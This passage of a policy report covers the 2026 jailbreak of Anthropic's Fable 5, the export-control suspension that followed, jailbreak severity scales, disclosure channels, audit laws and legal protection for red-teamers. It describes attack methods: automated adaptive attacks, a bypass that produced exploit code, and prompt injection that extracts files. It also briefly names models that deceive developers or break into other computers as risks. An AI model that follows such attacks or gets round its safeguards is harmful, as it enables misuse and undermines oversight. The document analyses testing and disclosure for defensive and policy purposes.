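The automated attacker could go back and try again whenever a filter blocked it. It completed 57% of the same tasks on Opus 4.8 with that model's ordinary safeguards, so the new safeguards made a large difference. The bounties were weaker tests because participants couldn't rewind a blocked conversation or automate their attacks through Anthropic's API. The UK institute was still working on its attack when Fable 5 came out.

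Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, though it did not describe them as unbreakable. Another tester, ALICE, could not complete any of the tasks but noticed that the filters blocked borderline requests inconsistently. Anthropic later said the bypass Amazon found was in the same borderline area.

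### Who told whom

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found the bypass while testing the newly released Fable 5, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about another matter. They encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called senior officials.

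Much of this reporting relies on unnamed sources. Amazon has confirmed only that governments sometimes ask it for advice on security risks.

| When (Eastern Time) | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| June 11 | Jassy tells White House officials, then Bessent | Two unnamed sources familiar with Amazon |
| June 12, early | Officials spend hours urging Anthropic to withdraw the model | An unnamed official |
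| June 12, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | An unnamed Anthropic source |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | The export-control directive arrives | Anthropic's public statement |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access | Herrera and Nolan; Axios |

The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no earlier sign that it saw Fable 5 as a national security threat. According to the official, the two sides argued for hours beforehand. Perhaps officials asked for the model's withdrawal without explaining how serious they considered the matter, but no published document shows whether they did.

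The directive, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get government approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving a foreign national inside the United States access counts as an export, even if that person works for Anthropic. The directive did not order a complete shutdown, but the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

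### A narrow jailbreak or a careless company

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as "narrow" and says that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new frontier model releases.

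Two and a half weeks later, Anthropic published more evidence in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It reported that the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could also write the exploit code. Anthropic shared the Amazon report with Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, who told Axios that the government's reaction seemed "way out of line" with its contents.

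Anthropic's statement on the night of the shutdown did not mention the exploit code, and the company later described the model's behavior as routine defensive work. But Anthropic's published list of what the filters should stop included exploit development. The safeguards therefore seem to have failed to block something they were meant to block, even if attackers could have got the same help from another model.

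Officials objected mainly to how Anthropic responded to the jailbreak. Tom's Hardware reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, publicly said the company had refused to fix it. Sacks said he believed this after talking to people inside and outside government, so his account is second-hand. An unnamed source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that fixing the problem or pausing access would have prevented the order. An unnamed official said other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos.

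The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved a list of 111 organizations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. Fortune (2026) mentions a suspicion that someone in China had gained access, though Anthropic said the White House never raised this with the company.

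Anthropic and the administration had also been fighting since the winter over military use of Claude. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw the order as further punishment. Sacks denied any connection. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand," wrote the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus.

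Anthropic has the better evidence on the technical question. It named the models it had compared with Fable 5, so others with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison, and the government has not published a competing analysis. Whether Anthropic dismissed the report too quickly is much harder to judge, because it could have been right that the jailbreak was minor and still have been slow to fix it.

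### How Fable 5 came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday, June 16, the talks had stalled. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say no one knows how to build such safeguards.

The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called this a "fragile truce".

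By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. That is a static result, so it does not show how well the classifier would work against an attacker who changed the technique to get around it. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The center is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. If its researchers thought the old safeguards were that strong, the order is harder to justify on technical grounds, but this is Anthropic's summary of their opinion.

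The Commerce Department dropped its license requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic listed four, some of which extended work it was already doing:

- giving government partners early access to major new models and their safeguards, so they can test both before release;
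- telling the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and sharing the safeguards built in response;
- providing staff and computing power for joint research;
- working with other companies toward a voluntary security standard.

### Scoring how bad a jailbreak is

Anthropic and the government had no common way to say how serious the Amazon finding was. Scales did exist. The bug-bounty program 0DIN, for example, scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10 with a formula published in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*:

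$$\text{score} = 10 \times (0.25\,B_V + 0.15\,B_M + 0.3\,R + 0.3\,F).$$

Here $B_V$ is the share of tested companies whose models the technique works on, and $B_M$ is the share of tested models it works on. $R$ reflects how well it works across subjects, and $F$ reflects how dangerous the resulting answers are.

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft of a different scale, written with its Glasswing partners, including Amazon. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Four scores determine the level:

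- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different attack tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the sum of the scores sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if a fix will take a long time or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with others.

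The two scales can rate the same jailbreak very differently. 0DIN gives 4 points out of 10 to a technique that works on every company's models, regardless of what it extracts. Anthropic would rate the same technique CJS-0 if attackers could get the same help from tools they already had. The bypass that took Fable 5 offline would also be CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that other models could do everything in the Amazon report.

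Measuring severity against existing tools is sensible, but it means the same behavior can become less serious over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A model that found it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have helped attackers a great deal, but one that finds it today doesn't help them because every scanner detects it. By the same logic, a jailbreak becomes less serious whenever a competitor releases a stronger model with weak safeguards.

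A low score also reflects only what someone has already extracted. The UK institute's attackers went from single answers to some steps of a longer attack in about two more days. An official told about a narrow bypass could reasonably ask how long an expert would need to widen it, and none of the four scores directly measures that.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are all members of the Frontier Model Forum, whose rating system Ferreira reported on in November. Both companies at the center of the June dispute therefore now belong to a body with a common proposal. However, neither draft binds the government, and a scale cannot prevent another dispute like this unless officials accept it too.

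### Nowhere obvious to send the report

Amazon told Anthropic first, as coordinated disclosure recommends. But the government then learned of the finding through a chief executive's phone call, and it issued the order before examining the evidence together with the two companies. The Frontier Model Forum already had a system for members, including Amazon and Anthropic, to share information about threats. Published accounts do not mention anyone using it in this case.

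Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a strong financial reason not to harm the company. A rival that found the next jailbreak might have the opposite incentive, since reporting it to the US government could take a competing product off the market. That is a good reason to send jailbreak reports to a neutral body that can check them before officials act.

The CERT Coordination Center, founded in the United States in 1988, accepts reports of software security flaws, tells every affected company and arranges when the details become public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want something similar for jailbreaks, with a shared severity scale and simultaneous notice to the relevant parts of government. In July, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the center's process, but it depends on AI companies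 choosing to take part.

Outsiders without Amazon's connections had fewer ways to report a jailbreak. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the company now called SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. By August 2026 Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI still excluded jailbreaks from any programs they had for reporting security flaws.

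Anthropic opened its HackerOne program for Fable 5 after the suspension. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. The program pays nothing. Anthropic's bounty for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons still forbids participants from disclosing weaknesses, even those it has fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference between the two programs reflects outside pressure, not the size of the danger.

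### Do penalties make developers stop looking?

A company that loses its best model for almost three weeks over a minor jailbreak might decide that it is safer not to find the next one. A small model shows when this would make financial sense. Let $C$ be the cost of a suspension and $r$ the probability that outsiders find and report a weakness the company hasn't looked for. Suppose that a company that reports the weakness itself pays a fraction $a$ of the full penalty. Not looking costs it an average of $rC$, and looking and reporting costs $aC$, so honesty is cheaper only if

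$$a < r.$$

If a suspension costs $100 million and outsiders have a 30% chance of finding the weakness, a company that doesn't look expects to lose $30 million. If self-reporting brings the full penalty, a company that finds the weakness and reports it loses $100 million. The government would have to cut the penalty for self-reported weaknesses by more than 70% to make reporting cheaper than not looking.

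But a company can also find the weakness, fix it and tell nobody, which may cost almost nothing. Penalties are therefore more likely to discourage companies from admitting weaknesses than from looking for them. Still, looking is risky when a weakness can't be fixed quickly, because it leaves a record that the company knew. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that fear of lawsuits could have this effect.

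The incentive also depends on what the government was punishing. If it suspended Fable 5 because a jailbreak existed, every developer has a reason to keep quiet about jailbreaks, since all of their models probably have some. If it acted because Anthropic was slow to respond, as unnamed officials suggest, developers have a reason to fix reported problems quickly. A 90-minute deadline and a letter without details made it hard for other companies to tell which explanation was right.

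Afterward, Anthropic invited more outsiders to attack Fable 5, promised to monitor important reporting channels around the clock, and agreed to tell the government about significant jailbreaks. This does not fit the prediction that it would stop looking for jailbreaks. But these promises are imperfect evidence, because Anthropic made most of them while it was trying to get its models back online and had to appear open whether or not it wanted to be.

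Other developers provide little evidence either way. As of August, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI had not responded by opening public channels for jailbreaks. But fear of a similar order cannot explain why SpaceXAI ignored Barton-Cooper's report, because that happened eight months before the suspension. The companies' joint work on a severity scale suggests that they wanted to make the government's reactions more predictable. They were also under other pressures by then, including the voluntary White House accord of September 2026.

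Developers might also conclude that test results have little influence on what the government does. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that at the end of June the government had asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, told developers to consider whether they needed controls to check users' nationality. Such checks might have kept Fable 5 available to Americans, but they would not have made it harder to jailbreak.

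None of this rules out a less visible effect, because the public can't see when a company keeps a weakness to itself or decides not to run a test. Regular figures on how many jailbreaks each company found itself, how serious they were and how long they took to fix would make a change easier to see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent clearinghouse publish similar figures for jailbreaks reported by outsiders, but these would include a company's own discoveries only if it chose to submit them.

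## Rules on outside audits and legal protection for testers

Three US state laws, a European code and a White House agreement now cover outside checks on the largest AI developers. Most require developers to describe their tests, or auditors to confirm that developers followed their own plans. Only the European Union's rules come close to requiring anyone to attack a defense, and they do not require the attack to adapt to it. People who attack a commercial model without an invitation can still lose their accounts or face a lawsuit.

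### Describing a test and running one

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply mainly to "large frontier developers", which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. The laws don't cover the university researchers behind Glaze, or a rich company that builds a strong model with fewer operations.

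| Rule | Duty | Outside tester | Access | Publication | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Describe safety practices | Optional | Not specified | Safety framework, summaries of risk assessments | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Describe safety practices | Optional | Not specified | Same as California | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Describe safety practices and pass them to an auditor | Independent auditor, every year | Materials the auditor reasonably needs | Summary and redacted audit report | Act in effect January 1, 2027; safety framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
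| EU code of practice | Evaluate models and make safeguards robust | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | The model, its internal signals and a version with few safeguards | Report to the EU's AI Office; evaluators control their own findings | Published July 2025 |
| White House accord | Set up controls, an internal team, an audit and board oversight | External auditor | Not announced | Roadmap for controls | Auditor hired by December 31, 2026; minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |

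CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces summaries of successive versions of California's bill. An early version would have gone further, making developers describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and, from 2030, hire an outside auditor every year. The final version has no audit requirement, but it does require a published framework describing how the developer "approaches" various subjects, such as following industry standards.

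New York requires the same framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The bill, New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires the framework to cover, among other subjects, the use of third parties to assess "the effectiveness of mitigations". A developer whose outside testers run only static tests can comply by describing those tests accurately.

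New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including for breaking its own framework. A company that promises 1,000 hours of adaptive attacks on each model therefore takes on a legal risk that a company with vaguer plans avoids. But companies must also publish how much they involved outside evaluators, which lets customers compare them.

New York and Illinois both prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, but exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. That exemption could protect an overconfident developer who sincerely counts existing attacks as adaptive, as Sabre's developers did.

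None of these rules requires a company to report a jailbreak it has found. New York and Illinois require reports of "critical safety incidents", which generally involve death, injury or other serious harm, or a model deceiving its developer. If testers find a universal jailbreak before anyone misuses it, the company can fix it or leave it unfixed without telling the state.

### What the Illinois auditor checks

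Illinois was the first state to require audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer picks and pays the auditor, and can require the auditor to work on its premises and take no copies.

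The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's section on frameworks and transparency. That section requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so the audit can enforce a framework's promise to run adaptive attacks. If the framework contains no such promise, the section doesn't require anyone, including the auditor, to attack the model. The auditor is entitled to "materials", which clearly include test records but may not include a working copy of the model.

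The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the audit as a shift from documenting how companies manage risk to showing that their processes operate as intended. This improves on self-reporting, but a process can operate as intended and still miss a weakness in the defense. For instance, the filter Llama Guard 3 stopped most prepared jailbreaks but did almost nothing against one adaptive attack. If a company's framework required testing only against the prepared jailbreaks, an auditor could correctly confirm that the company had run those tests and reported the results.

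An auditor who wanted to do more would have few standards to follow. Illinois tells auditors to use "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) found that technical standards were lacking and that few organizations could assess frontier models rigorously and securely. New York's regulator can consider extra publication requirements, and could use that power to make companies publish how long testers attacked each safeguard, what they knew about it, and whether they could adapt after a failed attack.

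### The European code

The EU's AI Act provides a stronger basis for requiring attacks. Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to evaluate them, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". Companies can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). The act is binding, but CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that the code is voluntary.

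The code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and gives jailbreaking and retraining attacks as examples of that pressure. A company can hardly show this without attacking its safeguards, but it might argue that testing them against a large collection of old jailbreaks is enough. The best counterargument is that the code also requires evaluations to be at least state of the art. A static test is hard to call state of the art after the 2025 retest of twelve language-model defenses, and when NIST recommends strong adaptive attacks. Regulators would have to make this argument, because these requirements don't use the word "adaptive".

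Companies must send the AI Office a report that explains how their safeguards meet the robustness requirement and where they fall short. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more. Five samples may be enough to show that a company used generic jailbreak templates, but not how hard its attackers tried.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the code also requires qualified independent evaluators to assess a model, unless the model is already proven comparably safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. Few such organizations exist, so the second exception could matter a lot.

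The code gives evaluators better access than any of the American rules do. Before release, this can include gradients, which make white-box attacks possible. After release, an "adequate number" of evaluators get free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Comparing the two shows the combined effect of the safeguards. However, a model that usually refuses can mask a weak filter. To find that weakness, a tester would want the filter on and the refusals off, and the code does not guarantee that combination.

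### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee that oversees everyone. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

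An auditor who must decide whether controls work has a broader job than one who checks compliance with a company's framework, and could reasonably insist on attacking the controls. It is unclear whether this will happen. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the auditors are to assess whether systems work as their designers intended. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, but a major concern is models breaking into other computers by themselves, which a company could test for without anyone trying a jailbreak.

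On December 3, the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a roadmap for controls by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the later date, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The deadline for hiring them is also a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first they may have little to audit against.

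The federal government tests some models itself. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up voluntary government access to models for up to 30 days before release, with a classified benchmarking process, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that, in August, the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting models. There are good reasons to keep test questions secret, but if the method is secret too, customers can't tell whether a model withstood an adaptive attack or a fixed list of questions.

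### Attacking without an invitation

Nobody needs permission to attack a model or defense they have downloaded, so most of the academic retests raised few legal problems. But the terms of service for commercial models usually forbid attempts to get around safeguards, and the company can close an account without going to court. Midjourney suspended the artist Reid Southen in late 2023 while he was testing whether its image generator would reproduce scenes from films.

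US computer-misuse law is a less likely threat to testers, but a more serious one. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who access a computer without authorization or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their access when they enter a part of the computer that is off limits to them, not when they misuse information they are entitled to see. A paying customer who types a jailbreak into a chatbot therefore seems unlikely to break this law, but a tester whose prompt injection extracts private files from someone else's assistant faces a much greater legal risk.

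Since 2022, the Justice Department has directed federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. This policy doesn't prevent companies from suing, and it doesn't bind prosecutors in other countries. It also concerns security flaws, and it is uncertain whether persuading a chatbot to write something dangerous counts as finding one.

Copyright law is a third worry, because Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. Researchers sought one for testing generative AI for bias and other harmful behavior, but the Librarian refused it in October 2024 on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. The Register found that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their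 own platforms, such as their power to suspend accounts, which an exemption would not have changed.

That reasoning is convincing about suspended accounts, but cautious researchers still have no clear answer on whether a jailbreak can violate section 1201. The Glaze team has warned that removing Glaze might be illegal, but Glaze does not stop anybody from viewing or copying a picture, so it is debatable whether it controls access at all.

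### Safe harbors and flaw reports

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two commitments to people who do good-faith research and follow the company's disclosure rules. A legal safe harbor is a promise not to sue them, and a technical safe harbor protects them from losing their accounts. Because a company cannot easily tell a researcher from a criminal from their prompts alone, Longpre and colleagues suggested letting independent bodies such as universities vouch for researchers, or at least giving suspended users a transparent appeal. More than 350 people signed an accompanying open letter.

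A legal safe harbor covers only people who keep to its conditions, so a criminal who poses as a researcher loses its protection by using a jailbreak to hurt someone. Protecting testers' accounts from suspension is riskier, since an account that stays open can go on extracting dangerous material while the company investigates. Vouching for testers in advance reduces this risk, though it favors people affiliated with a university.

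A year later, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and another large group, proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, company programs that accept reports on a wide range of flaws and protect the people who submit them, and a center that passes each report to every company affected. The reporting tool FLARE-AI already provides part of this system.

Testers now have some protection. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programs for other companies, introduced a safe harbor for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorized, take no legal action over it, and waive conflicting terms of service. The safe harbor covers only systems the company controls. Anthropic's own programs still differ on whether testers may publish their findings.

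The EU code has the most detailed protection in the rules covered here. Companies that follow it may not use "legal or technical retaliation" against independent evaluators for testing or publishing, which covers both of Longpre's safe harbors. In return, evaluators must not deliberately:

- disrupt the service without permission;
- misuse confidential user data;
- create a significant risk to public safety;
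- use what they find to threaten anyone.

Evaluators must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, and the company normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. It can delay longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. The company may not train its models on the evaluators' tests without permission, which keeps those tests useful for the next model.

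The legal protection appears alongside the rules for evaluators whom the company has selected using its published criteria, so an uninvited outsider who finds a jailbreak probably can't rely on it. American state laws don't protect outsiders either. California protects only employees who report a serious danger, and Illinois covers only employees responsible for critical safety incidents.

### Reviewing research before it begins

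Other rules could restrict the attackers. Biologists have faced such rules for longer than computer scientists have. Under a US policy that took effect in May 2025, researchers with federal funding had to identify experiments that might, for example, make a dangerous microbe more transmissible. Their institution then reviewed the work and drew up a plan to reduce the risk, and the funding agency had to approve. An executive order issued the day before the policy took effect directed officials to revise or replace it.

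Security and AI conferences review research when it is submitted. USENIX Security requires papers to discuss ethics and expects authors to share their code or justify withholding it. At NeurIPS, reviewers can refer a paper to ethics reviewers, whose advice helps the organizers decide whether to accept it.

| Field | Who reviews | When | What reviewers can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| US life sciences | The institution and the funding agency | Before and during the work | Money, the experiment, details of the results |
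| Security conferences | Program committee, with ethics specialists | After submission | The paper's acceptance |
| AI conferences | Ethics reviewers, for referred papers | After submission | The paper's acceptance |

Conferences review papers after the experiments are over, so rejecting a paper cannot undo the experiment. In 2021, researchers at the University of Minnesota withdrew a paper that the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy had accepted. They had already sent deliberately flawed code to the volunteers who maintain Linux to see whether they would notice, and the volunteers were furious. If a conference rejects a paper that describes an attack, the researchers can also post the attack online that evening.

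Earlier review can prevent harm that later review can't. This matters a lot when the work itself is hazardous, as work with viruses can be, but most private attacks on AI defenses are not hazardous in themselves.

### The case against mandatory review

Delay is the most practical objection. In 2011 two groups made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. That December, a US advisory board recommended publishing their papers without key details. Officials found no workable way to share those details only with people who needed them, though the DNA-screening researchers later did. In March 2012 the board reversed itself after seeing revised papers, and the journals published them in May and June. Flu researchers had meanwhile announced a 60-day pause in such work, but it lasted a year.

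An AI defense may be replaced several times a year, so slow approval can leave testers little time to attack it. Suppose a company replaces its filter every three months and approving a test takes two months. Testers would then have one month to attack each filter, after users had already relied on it untested for two. Criminals could attack it during those two months because they wouldn't seek approval.

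Mandatory review could also give the largest companies control over who tests them. Many of the best attackers work for those companies, so a review board would probably recruit its experts there. Its members could delay an embarrassing attack on their employer's product, or be harder on outsiders they had never met. Large companies can also hire staff to handle applications, while someone like Munirathinam, who tests his own detectors alone, would have to do the paperwork himself.

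Under this kind of review, a developer would need permission to find out whether a defense works, but not to release it with a reassuring score from a static test. Following a defense-only norm would then be the easiest way to comply.

These objections are weaker for self-spreading attacks and for tests that generate real instructions for a biological weapon. In both cases, someone other than the tester should check the precautions. For ordinary jailbreaks, review makes more sense at release than before the work begins. It could cover working attack code but exempt private tests of a developer's own system. A deadline like the EU's 30 business days would keep reviewers from blocking publication by doing nothing.
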